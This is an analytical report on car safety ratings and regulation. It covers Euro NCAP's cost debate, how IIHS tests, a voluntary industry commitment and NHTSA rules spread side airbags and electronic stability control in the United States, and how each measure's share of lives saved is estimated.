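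Euro NCAP denies that safety equipment is driving up prices. According to Smy's *Safety tech not making new cars too expensive, says Euro NCAP*, its technical director, Richard Schram, argues that ratings bring equipment into high-volume cars, and that this scale then reduces its cost. Schram accepts that Dacia aims for three stars to save money, but says such a car is still significantly better than the law requires. Neither side has published figures for what a fourth or fifth star adds to the price.

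As a compromise, Euro NCAP can give a car two ratings, one for the standard version and one for the version with an optional safety pack. The CUPRA Raval has four stars as standard and five with the pack. To qualify, manufacturers must sell enough packs, and they must eventually make the equipment standard. Until then, the company can advertise the car with five stars, though some buyers will own the four-star version.

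The three Chinese cars that earned five stars alongside the Raval weaken the argument about cost. They had the necessary equipment as standard, and such cars are often cheaper than their established rivals, according to *Three Chinese EVs score five stars in latest Euro NCAP test*. Their manufacturers may be able to afford this because production costs are lower in China, so the comparison does not prove that Dacia could do the same.

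In October 2026 Fiat's new head, Arnaud Belloni, said that the ratings had become too complicated for ordinary buyers, according to tportal's *Fiatov šef otvorio zanimljivu raspravu* (2026). Fiat was then developing a cheap electric car that might have fewer driver aids. On 3 December icar's *מבחן בטיחות לקטנות* (2026) reported on a Euro NCAP study of small, inexpensive cars in which BYD did very well and two other Chinese brands, Leapmotor and Chery, did badly. Leapmotor had earned five stars for the larger B05 three months earlier, so a top rating for one model doesn't guarantee that the manufacturer's cheaper models will also do well.

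## Side airbags in the United States, 1997 to 2012

American crash tests seem to have influenced which part of the body side airbags protected. Until 2003 the only American side rating measured the danger to the chest, and more cars had side airbags for the chest than for the head. IIHS then introduced a test in which the barrier could strike an unprotected head. By late 2006 manufacturers planned to fit head protection to nine tenths of their 2010 models. But by then they had also made a voluntary commitment on head protection, and NHTSA had proposed a mandate, so the ratings were only part of the reason.

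### The first side airbags

Kahane (2007), in *An Evaluation of Side Impact Protection*, counts more than 9,000 deaths in 2003 in crashes that began with a side impact, or 29 per cent of all deaths in cars and light trucks. The side of a car has little structure to absorb a blow and little space between the door and the person, so a side airbag has to inflate within 10 to 20 milliseconds. A torso bag comes out of the seat or the door and cushions the chest. A curtain drops from the roof rail over the window and protects the head. A combination bag rises from the seat and protects both the head and the chest.

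Mercedes-Benz and Volvo introduced side airbags to the American market on 1996 models, and BMW, Cadillac, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen followed on some of their 1997 models. The table sets the share of new vehicles with each kind of protection beside the main events:

| Date | Event | Chest | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | First side airbags on sale | under 2% | none |
| 1997 | Government side ratings begin | | |
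| 1998 | First head airbags on sale | | 0.04% |
| 2002 | | 38% | 22% |
| 2003 | IIHS side ratings begin | nearly 30% | nearly 20% |
| December 2003 | Manufacturers' voluntary commitment | | |
| May 2004 | NHTSA proposes a mandate | | |
| August 2005 | Congress orders a final rule by July 2008 | | |
| September 2007 | Commitment reaches half of production; final rule published | | |
| September 2009 | Commitment reaches all production | 72% (planned) | 90% (planned) |
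| September 2010 | Phase-in of the mandate begins, a year later than first planned | | |
| August 2014 | Phase-in of the mandate ends | | |

The figures up to 2003 are for cars. The last two are for 2010 models and include light trucks. They come from plans that seven manufacturers, with about 90 per cent of sales, gave NHTSA after it asked for them in October 2006, so actual production may have differed.

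Differences in counting may explain part of the fall between 2002 and 2003, but NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Side Impact Protection* (2004) confirms that a smaller share of 2003 models than of 2002 models had side airbags. Side airbags were therefore not spreading steadily before the IIHS test, and some manufacturers were evidently willing to leave them out again. After six years of government side ratings, the airbags were still not normal equipment.

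Fear of injuring children may have made manufacturers slower to install side airbags. Frontal airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children, according to Mueller's *Airbags*. In 1999 manufacturers, suppliers and IIHS formed a group to write voluntary tests for children sitting too close to a side airbag, and NHTSA began telling buyers which models met them. The danger turned out to be small. By 2007 NHTSA had investigated more than 110 crashes in which a side airbag inflated and found that the airbags had caused no deaths and one serious injury, to a 76-year-old man.

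### Why the head mattered in only one of the tests

For its side ratings, NHTSA used a faster version of the crash test in FMVSS 214, its standard on side impacts. In the legal version, a 3,000-pound barrier on wheels, with a crushable aluminium face, hits the side of a stationary car at 33.5 mph. Its wheels point 27 degrees to one side, so the crash resembles one car at 30 mph striking another that is crossing its path at 15 mph. The standard limited the acceleration of the dummy's pelvis and an average of two chest readings:

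Thoracic Trauma Index = (peak rib acceleration + peak lower-spine acceleration) / 2

A dummy that records 70 g at the ribs and 60 g at the spine has an index of 65. The legal limit was 85 for a four-door car and 90 for a two-door car. The star ratings depended on the same index.

Manufacturers could meet the standard without airbags by reinforcing the doors and the frame around them and adding padding. The averages that Kahane gives for people in the front seats show how far they went beyond it:

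| | Two-door cars | Four-door cars |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | 90 | 85 |
| 1981–1985 models | 114 | 85 |
| Certified to the standard, no side airbags | 69 | 63 |
| Certified to the standard, with side airbags | 44 | 48 |

A chest airbag could therefore earn a car more stars even if it already comfortably met the law. This is consistent with the early lead of chest airbags over head airbags, but chest airbags also reached the market two years earlier, and the first ones appeared before the ratings did.

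A head curtain did not improve a car's score on the index. Adding a limit on head injury to the test would have made little difference, because the barrier represented the average vehicle of the 1980s and its front was too low to reach the head. NHTSA ran the test on a Ford Focus and a Chevrolet Impala without side airbags, using a newer dummy that could measure blows to the head. The drivers' head injury readings were 137 and 69, against a limit of 1,000.

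By 2001, half of the new vehicles that Americans bought were light trucks, many of them with much higher fronts than cars. IIHS shaped its barrier like the front of a pickup or SUV and ran it straight into the driver's side at 31 mph. The barrier weighed 3,300 pounds and carried slightly less energy than the one in the test required by law, so the greater danger to the head came from its height. IIHS put dummies the size of a small woman in the driver's seat and the seat behind it, because short people are more likely to hit their heads on the striking vehicle. The rating took account of the dummies' injury readings, how well the car protected their heads, and how far the pillar between the doors moved inward.

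When IIHS tested the Dodge Stratus without its optional side airbags, the barrier pushed into the passenger compartment and hit the driver dummy's head. In the redesigned car, the 2008 Dodge Avenger, a standard curtain airbag kept the barrier away from the dummy's head. Mueller points out that the airbag may be the only thing between a person's head and the other vehicle, since window glass can shatter. IIHS did not formally require airbags, but every vehicle that has earned a good side rating since 2003 has had side airbags that protect the head.

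In 2004 IIHS tested 10 moderately priced midsize cars, and all 10 earned poor ratings without side airbags. Only the Honda Accord, the Toyota Camry and the Chevrolet Malibu earned good ratings with optional side airbags. Four years later, all seven midsize cars in a new round of tests had standard side airbags, and all but the Kia Optima earned a good side rating, according to Automotive Fleet's *Midsize Cars Show Improved Side-Impact Protection* (2008). The two rounds are not perfectly comparable because the second included luxury models, but it also included family cars such as the Malibu and the Nissan Altima.

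Airbags alone did not guarantee a good result. The 2004 Hyundai Sonata had standard combination airbags but still earned a poor rating. The driver dummy's readings indicated broken ribs and internal injuries, and the rear dummy's head hit the car's interior. The mechanically identical Optima did much better after a redesign that included curtain airbags for both rows of seats.

### The commitment of December 2003

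On 4 December 2003, two manufacturers' associations and IIHS announced a voluntary commitment to protect people better when a light truck hits a car. Fifteen manufacturers signed, including all the largest. The part on side impacts had two deadlines and covered cars and light trucks weighing up to 8,500 pounds fully loaded.

By 1 September 2007, at least half of each company's production had to limit the driver's head injury reading in one of two tests. One was a government test that NHTSA had introduced in 1998 as an option for cars with head airbags, in which the car slides sideways into a pole. The other was the IIHS barrier test, with a limit of 779 for a head injury criterion measured over at most 15 milliseconds instead of the usual 36. By 1 September 2009, all production had to meet the IIHS limit, and the pole test no longer counted. The manufacturers had thus adopted a test that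 insurers designed for a consumer rating as the standard for nearly every new passenger vehicle in the country.

The companies' commitment covered only the driver's head and did not include a promise to earn good ratings. The IIHS rating also covered the chest, the pelvis, the rear passenger and the car's structure. A company could exempt any vehicle if it decided that the vehicle could not meet the limit for "basic practicability and functionality reasons" and would otherwise have to be withdrawn from the market.

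The timing suggests that manufacturers were also thinking about regulation, which they had good reason to expect when they signed the commitment. The commitment was a response to NHTSA's administrator, Jeffrey Runge, who had called on the industry to deal with the danger that light trucks posed to people in cars. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety had petitioned for a mandatory pole test in 1998, and NHTSA had agreed to consider it. In July 2003 NHTSA had published a rulemaking plan that listed better side protection among its most promising projects.

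### The proposed rule and the order from Congress

NHTSA proposed the rule in May 2004. In its new test, a car slides sideways at 20 mph into a rigid pole, at an angle of 75 degrees and in line with the dummy's head. A vehicle would have to pass with a dummy the size of an average man and again with one the size of a small woman. Crashes into narrow objects such as trees and poles cause about a fifth of the deaths and serious injuries in side impacts.

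A pole reaches the window whatever the height of the car, so an unprotected head hits the pole. In NHTSA's earlier pole tests at a right angle, a Saturn L200 had a head injury reading of 11,071 without its curtain and 579 with it. The new test was harder because the car hit the pole at a slant, which moves the head forward as well as sideways, so it can miss a narrow airbag. A 1999 Nissan Maxima with a combination bag had a reading of 130 at a right angle and 5,254 at the new angle.

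In August 2005 Congress ordered NHTSA to complete a rule on side protection by July 2008, which made some kind of rule practically certain. Before the order, manufacturers could hope that NHTSA would drop the proposal, as it dropped its offset standard that same year.

NHTSA published the final rule on 11 September 2007. It was originally to apply to 20 per cent of each large manufacturer's vehicles up to 8,500 pounds from September 2009, 50 and 75 per cent in the following two years, and all of them from September 2012. Vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds were to have another year. In 2008, after petitions to reconsider the rule, NHTSA postponed the start to September 2010 and extended the phase-in to August 2014. Companies could earn credits by complying early. Like the commitment, the rule limits dummy readings and does not mention airbags, although manufacturers typically use them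 to comply.

### How much side airbags reduce the risk of death

Estimates of the benefit vary widely. Braver and Kyrychenko published an early one through IIHS in 2003. McCartt and Kyrychenko produced another in 2007, the year of Kahane's first study, and Kahane updated his own figures in 2014. All of them give the reduction in the risk of death for people sitting on the side that was hit:

| Study | People | Protection | Reduction |
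|---|---|---|---|
| Braver and Kyrychenko, 2003 | Drivers | Head and torso | 45% |
| McCartt and Kyrychenko, 2007 | Car drivers | Head | 37% |
| McCartt and Kyrychenko, 2007 | SUV drivers | Head | 52% |
| Kahane, 2007 | Front-seat occupants | Head and torso | 24% |
| Kahane, 2007 | Front-seat occupants | Torso only | 12% |
| Kahane, 2014 | Front-seat occupants | Curtain and torso bag | 31% |
| Kahane, 2014 | Front-seat occupants | Combination bag | 25% |

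Much of the disagreement probably comes from small samples. NHTSA pointed out that Braver and Kyrychenko had data on fewer crashes than its own analysts. Kahane's first study also had limited data on head airbags, which became common only after 2000. He included front passengers as well as drivers, and he combined types of head protection that he later found to differ in effect. As data accumulated, the insurers' estimate for cars fell from 45 to 37 per cent, while the government's rose from 24 to 31 per cent for curtains with torso bags. A reduction of about a third is a reasonable estimate from the later studies of cars.

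IIHS researchers also compared death rates between vehicles with different side ratings, using crashes from 2000 to 2009. When another vehicle or object hit the driver's side, drivers of vehicles rated good were 70 per cent less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The reduction was 64 per cent for vehicles rated acceptable and 49 per cent for those rated marginal. Every vehicle in the study had head and torso airbags as standard, so these figures reflect other differences between the vehicles rather than the effect of having airbags. Of the grades that make up the rating, the structure grade was most closely related to the risk of death. The rating therefore gave manufacturers a reason to strengthen the car as well as to install airbags.

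### NHTSA's accounting

In the proposal, NHTSA estimated that the rule would save 1,027 lives a year if manufacturers used curtains and torso bags, or 686 if they used cheaper combination bags. The 2007 final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Protection in Interior Impact*, lowered the estimate for curtains and torso bags to 311. The average added cost fell from $177 to $33 a vehicle, although adding a full system to a vehicle with no side airbags cost $243.

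NHTSA gave two reasons for the lower figures. First, the final rule's baseline was manufacturers' plans for 2011 models, about 93 per cent of which would have some kind of side airbag, whereas the proposal had used the mix of airbags in 2003 models. Second, NHTSA assumed that every 2011 model would have electronic stability control (ESC), which prevents many of the skids that end with a car hitting a tree sideways. Manufacturers planned ESC for only 71 per cent of those models, but NHTSA expected more, partly because a separate mandate required ESC on all 2012 models.

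NHTSA's numbers contain a third reason. The proposal started from 2,874 deaths a year in the kinds of crash that the rule addressed, and the final analysis from 2,311. NHTSA had used more recent crashes and adjusted for the voluntary commitment, among other things. ESC then reduced the 2,311 deaths to 2,042. If the lives that airbags could save fell in proportion to these totals, the reduction from 1,027 to 311 divides roughly as follows:

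| Assumption added | Lives saved by the rule each year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, with 2003 airbags | 1,027 | |
| Fewer relevant deaths | about 826 | −201 |
| ESC on every vehicle | about 730 | −96 |
| Airbags planned for 2011 models | 311 | −419 |

On this estimate, planned airbags account for nearly 60 per cent of the reduction and ESC for about 13 per cent. ESC's share may be too low, because ESC mostly prevents crashes into poles and trees, where head airbags are especially valuable. But NHTSA removed only 269 deaths from its total because of ESC, so even if airbags would have prevented all of them, ESC would explain well under half of the reduction.

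In a footnote to the final rule, NHTSA estimated that putting side airbags in all vehicles rather than none would save 976 lives a year. It credited the rule with 311 of these, so it was attributing the other 665, or about two thirds, to airbags that manufacturers already planned to install. Both totals assume that every vehicle has electronic stability control, so that does not change the proportions.

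The costs show the same change. At the time of the proposal, a pair of combination bags cost $121, and the average vehicle still needed $91 of equipment to comply, so manufacturers had already made about a quarter of the necessary spending in their 2003 models. By the time of the final rule, they planned to spend $210 of the $243 that a full system cost, or 86 per cent.

The 665 lives should not all be credited to voluntary action. Manufacturers submitted their plans more than two years after the proposal and more than a year after the order from Congress, so they probably planned some of the airbags because of the coming rule. NHTSA's method counts those airbags in the baseline. The 311 lives are therefore better understood as a minimum for the rule's effect, if NHTSA's other assumptions are right.

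### How much credit the ratings deserve

The IIHS test, the commitment and the proposed rule all came within about a year, so the timing of adoption cannot separate their effects. Nearly all the companies signed the commitment, so there are also too few non-signers for a comparison. The kinds of protection that manufacturers chose are better evidence of what influenced them.

Manufacturers planned head protection for 90 per cent of 2010 models and torso bags for 72 per cent. If they had mainly been preparing for the proposed rule, the two shares should have been nearly equal, because the rule required protection for the chest and pelvis as well as the head in both front seats. NHTSA found that the share with head protection was similar across companies, while the share with torso bags varied greatly, especially in light trucks. One would expect this pattern from companies that had all promised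 to protect the driver's head by the same date but had made no promise about the chest.

The proposed rule covered vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, but the commitment stopped at 8,500, so the heaviest pickups faced only the proposed rule. Among 2005 models, the Dodge Ram 2500 was the only heavy-duty pickup that offered side curtains, even as an option. In NHTSA's pole test its curtain failed to inflate, and the dummy's head injury reading was 5,748. The prospect of a mandate several years away had evidently done little to bring side curtains to these trucks. However, the older side-impact crash test had never applied to them either, so their manufacturers had more work to do on them.

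The commitment thus seems to explain the near-universal plans for head protection better than the expected rule does, but both the ratings and the regulator influenced it. IIHS provided the test and the limit, and had shown that popular cars did badly without head airbags. Pressure from NHTSA pushed the companies to agree on a deadline. Without the ratings, they might have promised something much easier to meet, such as the older test that cars could pass without any airbag. Many would probably have kept selling side airbags as an option on cheaper cars if they hadn't expected a rule.

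The evidence that the ratings had a separate effect is strongest for the change from optional to standard side airbags in midsize cars. In early 2008 the commitment required head protection on only half of each company's production, and the mandate had not yet taken effect. All seven cars that IIHS tested went further than either required at the time. This doesn't prove that the ratings caused the change, because companies could have met the commitment by starting with their most popular models. But a poor rating for the standard version gave them a reason to put those models first.

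The government's star ratings contributed less to the spread of side airbags. They may have encouraged torso bags and stronger doors, but they gave manufacturers no reason to protect the head. NHTSA did not add a pole test to its ratings until the 2011 models, just as the phase-in of its own mandate began.

### What the mandate still added

NHTSA's tests of 2004 and 2005 models show why a car could satisfy the commitment and still need changes to meet the rule. About 80 per cent of the vehicles with head airbags met the new limit for the head, but only 56 per cent of those with torso bags met the limit for the chest. Several vehicles protected a dummy of one size and not the other. These are the head injury readings of five of them in the new pole test, where the limit was 1,000:

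| Model | Small woman | Average man |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Five Hundred | 1,173 | 422 |
| Toyota Sienna | 2,019 | 667 |
| Saturn Ion | 5,203 | 806 |
| Ford Expedition | 5,661 | 689 |
| Subaru Forester | 160 | 2,054 |

The Sienna, Ion, Expedition and Five Hundred had curtain airbags. A short driver sits closer to the steering wheel, so in the first three vehicles the smaller dummy's head hit the uninflated front edge of the curtain. In the Five Hundred, the curtain opened about 25 milliseconds after the head hit the pole. The Forester had combination bags, and the door pushed the bag backwards, away from the larger dummy's head.

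The Volkswagen Jetta and the Honda Accord had both earned good side ratings from IIHS, but both exceeded the limit for force on the pelvis in the pole test with the smaller dummy. The force was 7,876 newtons in the Jetta and 10,848 in the Accord, against a limit of 5,525. The IIHS rating does include the pelvis, but its test uses a wide barrier, which loads the body differently from a pole.

The rule therefore required wider curtains, better sensors and more torso bags, and it extended protection to the front passenger and to heavier trucks. It also replaced the exemption that manufacturers could grant themselves with a short list of exclusions written by NHTSA. NHTSA estimated that curtains and torso bags with two sensors would cost $1.8 million to $2.3 million per life saved, counting prevented injuries as a fraction of a life. The rule accounted for about a third of the total benefit of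 side airbags but only 14 per cent of the cost, probably because widening an airbag costs less than adding one.

Voluntary adoption also brought forward the start of the mandate. NHTSA had proposed to start the phase-in four years after the final rule and cover all light vehicles after six. It cut the four-year wait to two because manufacturers' plans were ahead of this schedule, but a postponement in 2008 added a year. Under the original timetable, a rule published in September 2007 would have started to apply in 2011 and covered all light vehicles in 2013. The actual phase-in began a year earlier but finished about a year later. The ratings and the commitment helped make the earlier start practical by helping to put airbags into cars, so they deserve a little of the credit for some of the lives saved that NHTSA attributed to the law.

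## Electronic stability control in the United States, 2003 to 2012

When NHTSA estimated the added benefit of its side-impact rule, it assumed that every new car would soon have electronic stability control (ESC). Only 10 per cent of 2003 models had it. By the summer of 2006, manufacturers planned to install it in 71 per cent of 2011 models, and a mandate then required it on all 2012 models. ESC spread almost as fast as head airbags had, although the government's star ratings gave it no direct credit and few buyers knew what it did.

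### How ESC detects and corrects a skid

In a bend, a car spins if its rear tyres lose grip first (oversteer) and ploughs straight on if its front tyres do (understeer). NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2007) explains how ESC detects and corrects each.

The computer first works out where the driver wants to go, from the car's speed and the angle of the steering wheel. It then checks how fast the car is rotating about a vertical axis, which is its yaw rate. A car that takes 10 seconds to drive halfway round a circle has turned through 180 degrees, so its yaw rate is 18 degrees a second. On a steady curve, the correct yaw rate follows from two other measurements:

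Yaw rate = sideways acceleration / speed

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared should turn at 4/20 = 0.2 radians a second, or about 11.5 degrees a second (a radian is about 57 degrees). If the yaw sensor reads 18 degrees a second, the rear is sliding outwards and the car is starting to spin, perhaps before the driver can feel it.

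ESC corrects a skid by braking a single wheel. If the car starts to spin in a left-hand bend, ESC brakes the right front wheel, which pulls the nose back to the right. If the car runs wide instead, ESC brakes the left rear wheel, which pulls the nose to the left. Most systems also reduce engine power.

Ordinary drivers need this help because they learn to steer in gentle conditions, where the car responds in proportion to how far they turn the wheel. On dry roads, that proportion no longer holds above a sideways acceleration of about half a g, and the steering movements they know stop working. An expert can do better, but steering has little effect once the front tyres are near their limit. ESC cannot create grip, so a car that enters a bend much too fast will still slide off the road, though without spinning. ESC also does nothing for a driver who has fallen asleep.

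The University of Iowa tested ESC on 120 drivers in a simulator. Each driver faced three emergencies: a vehicle pulling out from the right, a bend that tightened unexpectedly and a sudden gust of wind. Drivers lost control in 50 of 180 trials without ESC and in 6 of 180 with it. In a second study, on a simulated wet road, the rate of lost control was 38 per cent without ESC and 2 per cent with it. But the number of crashes in that study did not differ significantly, because drivers who steered well could avoid every obstacle without ESC.

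### Why buyers could hardly judge it

A buyer learns almost nothing about ESC from a test drive, because it acts only in a skid, and then so smoothly that the driver usually does not notice. Making it more noticeable could be dangerous. In the second Iowa study, drivers who heard a sound when ESC intervened left the road in 15 per cent of trials, compared with 7 per cent for drivers whose ESC gave no signal.

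Manufacturers sold ESC under at least 11 trade names, including AdvanceTrac, StabiliTrak and Vehicle Stability Assist. Safety Research & Strategies (2004), a vehicle safety consultancy, reported that almost a decade after ESC's introduction, most consumers had not heard of it or did not know what it did. It cited a paper by researchers from MIT, Northeastern University and Ferrari, who called such systems "both invisible and almost incomprehensible" to customers. The researchers wrote that even Ferrari's customers could not assess a car's handling accurately.

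Published ratings are most useful for features that buyers cannot assess themselves, such as electronic stability control (ESC). But NHTSA did not begin recommending ESC in its ratings until the 2011 models, when its own mandate already required ESC on nearly every new vehicle.

### From luxury cars to the whole market

Mercedes-Benz and BMW introduced ESC to the United States in 1997, on some of their most expensive cars. BMW had made it standard on every model by 2001, and Mercedes-Benz on all but one by 2000. Dang (2007), in *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) Systems*, gives the fitment rates for the following years. The figures for 2005 and 2006 models are expected sales, and "domestic" includes vehicles that foreign companies built in America:

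| Model year | Domestic cars | Domestic light trucks | Imported cars | Imported light trucks | All new vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 3.5% | 4.9% | 36.6% | 31.8% | 9.7% |
| 2004 | 7.7% | 10.2% | 45.5% | 48.4% | 15.9% |
| 2005 | 8.2% | 15.2% | 40.5% | 63.4% | 19.2% |
| 2006 | 10.0% | 26.6% | 54.3% | 73.5% | 28.6% |

ESC was far more common in imported vehicles than in domestic ones, and by 2006 it was much more common in light trucks than in cars. Nine out of ten domestic cars still lacked it that year. For 2011, manufacturers planned to install ESC in 65 per cent of cars and 77 per cent of light trucks, or 71 per cent of vehicles overall.

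### How NHTSA divided the benefit

NHTSA's final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), estimated that ESC would prevent 5,300 to 9,600 deaths a year once every light vehicle on the road had it. NHTSA attributed 1,547 to 2,534 of these prevented deaths (26 to 29 per cent) to the rule, and the rest to vehicles that would have had ESC without it.

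The calculation starts with the deaths in crashes that ESC might prevent. NHTSA multiplied them by the share of 2011 models that would lack ESC without the rule, and then by the proportion of such crashes that ESC prevents:

| Crashes | Deaths a year | 2011 models without ESC | Crashes prevented by ESC | Deaths prevented by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, single-vehicle | 7,717 | 35% | 35% | 945 |
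| Light trucks, single-vehicle | 7,480 | 23% | 35% to 67% | 602 to 1,152 |
| Light trucks, at fault in a crash with another vehicle | 4,995 | 23% | 0 to 38% | 0 to 437 |
| Total | | | | 1,547 to 2,534 |

The range for light trucks is wide because NHTSA had crash data on SUVs and a few large vans but not on pickups or minivans. For the low estimate, the agency assumed that ESC helps light trucks no more than it helps cars.

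The rule's share of the benefit depends mainly on the 71 per cent baseline. NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2006) used the same baseline and called it "voluntary compliance", which gives manufacturers too much credit. Congress had already ordered NHTSA to issue a rule to reduce rollovers, using criteria "consistent with stability enhancing technologies", with a proposal due by October 2006 and a final rule by April 2009. The law dates from 10 August 2005, according to GAO's *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), and manufacturers filed their plans about a year later. They knew by then that an ESC mandate was likely, so the baseline includes some adoption in anticipation of it.

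The earlier fitment rates give a rough idea of how much the order influenced the plans. The 2006 models were reaching dealers around the time of the order, so it can have had little influence on their 29 per cent fitment rate. Between 2003 and 2006, fitment rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would have reached 60 per cent in 2011, 11 points below the plans. On that assumption, the order and the rule together would be responsible for ESC in about 40 per cent of new vehicles, rather than the 29 per cent implied by the plans. But fitment was accelerating. It rose by 9.4 points in the last of those years, and at that pace it would have reached 76 per cent in 2011, slightly above the plans. The trend is therefore compatible with anything from no effect of the order on the plans to a substantial one.

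One piece of evidence from before the order suggests a small effect. In November 2004, Safety Research & Strategies reported that industry insiders expected nearly all vehicles on the American market to have ESC by 2010, but it did not name the insiders and added that manufacturers were said to balk at the price. An anticipation effect is most likely in cars, because few domestic cars had ESC in 2006 and the planned increase was steep.

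### Which causes came early enough

The rollover ratings and the scandal over deaths in Ford Explorers date from 2000 and 2001, so they could have influenced every model year in the fitment table. But adding ESC did not improve a vehicle's original rollover rating, which was based on measurements of the parked vehicle. A manufacturer could earn more stars by making an SUV wider, as several did.

The driving test that NHTSA later added to the rating gave manufacturers a better reason to install ESC, since it checked whether the wheels left the ground. Some SUVs have an extra function called roll stability control, which uses the same hardware as ESC. When the vehicle is about to tip, the system brakes one or both front wheels hard, so the vehicle runs wide of the driver's intended path but stays upright. NHTSA names roll stability control, along with wider tracks, as a response to its rollover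 ratings.

The faster spread of ESC in domestic light trucks than in domestic cars is consistent with pressure over rollovers. Cost may also have contributed. ESC requires antilock brakes, and NHTSA put the cost of the brakes at $368 and of the additional ESC parts at $111. NHTSA expected 99 per cent of 2011 light trucks to have antilock brakes, and its cost figures imply about 86 per cent for cars. Adding ESC therefore cost $111 for almost every truck, but $479 for some cars. More than a third of imported cars already had ESC in 2003, which neither rollovers nor the cost of brakes explains. The most likely reason is that many of them were luxury cars, whose makers had adopted ESC before the rollover ratings existed.

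In 2003, Toyota published a study of ESC's effect on crashes among its own cars in Japan. NHTSA's first results, in September 2004, showed 35 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes in cars with ESC and 67 per cent fewer in SUVs. IIHS published similar findings the same autumn. These studies came too late to affect the designs of 2003 and 2004 models, though a manufacturer could have responded quickly by making an optional system standard. Manufacturers had much more time to consider the findings in their plans for 2011. The larger benefit for SUVs also gave them another reason to start with SUVs.

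IIHS made ESC a condition of its Top Safety Pick award for 2007. This requirement came too late to explain the 29 per cent fitment rate of 2006 models, and it could have affected the plans filed in summer 2006 only if manufacturers expected it. It gave them a reason to fit ESC to models that might win the award, but it was in effect for only about two years before the mandate began to phase in with 2009 models.

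Ratings therefore did less to spread ESC than to spread head airbags. ESC's early growth looks mostly like the usual spread of a new technology from expensive models to cheaper ones, with some help from rollover ratings in SUVs. The cost per vehicle also fell from $500–$700 to less than $150, according to Safety Research & Strategies. The two organisations that ran the American ratings probably had more influence through their crash research, which showed manufacturers and Congress that ESC worked.

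### What the mandate added

NHTSA proposed the rule in September 2006 and published the final version in April 2007, two years before the deadline. It also made the phase-in steeper than it had proposed:

| Model year | Proposed | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 30% | 55% |
| 2010 | 60% | 75% |
| 2011 | 90% | 95% |
| 2012 | 100% | 100% |

For 2011 models, the required share of vehicles with ESC was 24 percentage points above what manufacturers had planned, though companies could count credits for complying early. The high initial requirement was practical only because so many vehicles already had ESC or were about to get it. NHTSA argued that a mandate was still necessary because ESC was relatively expensive. The rule cost an average of $58 per vehicle and less than $450,000 per life saved, counting each prevented injury as a fraction of a life. By a similar measure, the side-impact rule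 cost at least $1.8 million per life saved.

Unlike the side-impact rule, the ESC rule requires the equipment itself, because NHTSA could not devise a single test that a manufacturer could pass only by installing ESC. The system must be able to brake each wheel separately, measure the yaw rate, monitor the driver's steering and reduce engine power.

The vehicle must also pass a driving test. While it travels at 50 mph, a machine turns the steering wheel sharply one way and then the other, holding it briefly before returning it to centre. The yaw rate must fall to no more than 35 per cent of its peak one second after the steering ends, and to no more than 20 per cent after 1.75 seconds. A system could meet these limits by making the vehicle barely respond to the steering wheel, so most vehicles must also move at least six feet sideways within 1.07 seconds of the steering starting.

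Joan Claybrook, who had launched the government's ratings and later led the consumer group Public Citizen, thought the rule was too weak. In *New Rule for Electronic Stability Control Shortchanges Drivers, Consumers* (2007), she welcomed the faster phase-in but said every system already on sale was more advanced than the rule required. The rule did not require roll stability control or include a test for understeer. She also argued that NHTSA had overstated the rule's benefit by using crash data from those more advanced systems.

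In the final rule, NHTSA responded to the concern about understeer by saying that it had no reliable test yet and that developing one would take several years. Existing systems had the parts needed to correct understeer, so the agency thought manufacturers were unlikely to remove that ability. This seems reasonable, since most of the cost is in the hardware. Still, Claybrook was right that the mandate mainly extended the existing technology to the remaining vehicles and did little to improve it.

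### How many crashes ESC prevents

Simply comparing the number of crashes in cars with and without ESC would be misleading, because the cars may cover different distances. Most studies therefore use a second type of crash, which ESC should not affect, as a substitute for distance. The calculation is:

Odds ratio = (A / B) / (C / D)

A is the number of relevant crashes, such as skids off the road, in cars with ESC, and B is the number of control crashes in those cars, such as being hit from behind. C and D are the same counts for cars without ESC. If cars with ESC had 40 skids and 200 control crashes, and cars without it had 80 and 200, the odds ratio would be 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. The researchers would conclude that ESC had halved the number of skids.

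Dang, who worked for NHTSA, applied this method to fatal crashes from 1997 to 2004 and to police reports from seven states. She compared models on which ESC had become standard with earlier versions that did not offer it:

| Crashes | Reduction in cars | Reduction in light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal single-vehicle | 36% | 63% |
| Fatal rollovers | 70% | 88% |
| Fatal, at fault in a crash with another vehicle | 19% | 34% |
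| All fatal | 14% | 28% |
| All police-reported | 8% | 10% |

The reductions of 19 and 14 per cent for cars are not statistically significant. NHTSA's accounting uses slightly different effectiveness figures, taken from a draft of this study. The study's main weakness is its sample, which consisted largely of luxury vehicles. In the 2004 version, Mercedes-Benz and BMW made up 61 per cent of the cars, and Toyota and Lexus made up 78 per cent of the SUVs.

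Charles Farmer of IIHS instead compared crashes per registered vehicle in otherwise identical models with and without ESC. In 2004 he found 41 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes with ESC, 56 per cent fewer fatal single-vehicle crashes and 34 per cent fewer fatal crashes of all kinds. In a 2010 update, which included fatal crashes up to 2008, he found reductions of 49 per cent in fatal single-vehicle crashes and 33 per cent in all fatal crashes. His estimates for all fatal crashes are higher than Dang's, perhaps because he did not adjust for differences in how far or how carefully people drove.

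Later NHTSA studies could include more ordinary vehicles. *Crash Prevention Effectiveness of Light-Vehicle Electronic Stability Control* (2011) used a national sample of police reports from 1997 to 2009. It found 35 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes in cars and 55 per cent fewer in light trucks. Rollovers were down by 65 per cent in cars and 69 per cent in light trucks. In 2014 Charles Kahane studied fatal crashes in 58 car models and 34 light truck models, and found that ESC reduced fatal rollovers by 60 per cent in cars and 74 per cent in light trucks. Both figures are lower than Dang's, which suggests that the early luxury sample somewhat exaggerated ESC's benefit.

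### The case that the benefit was overstated

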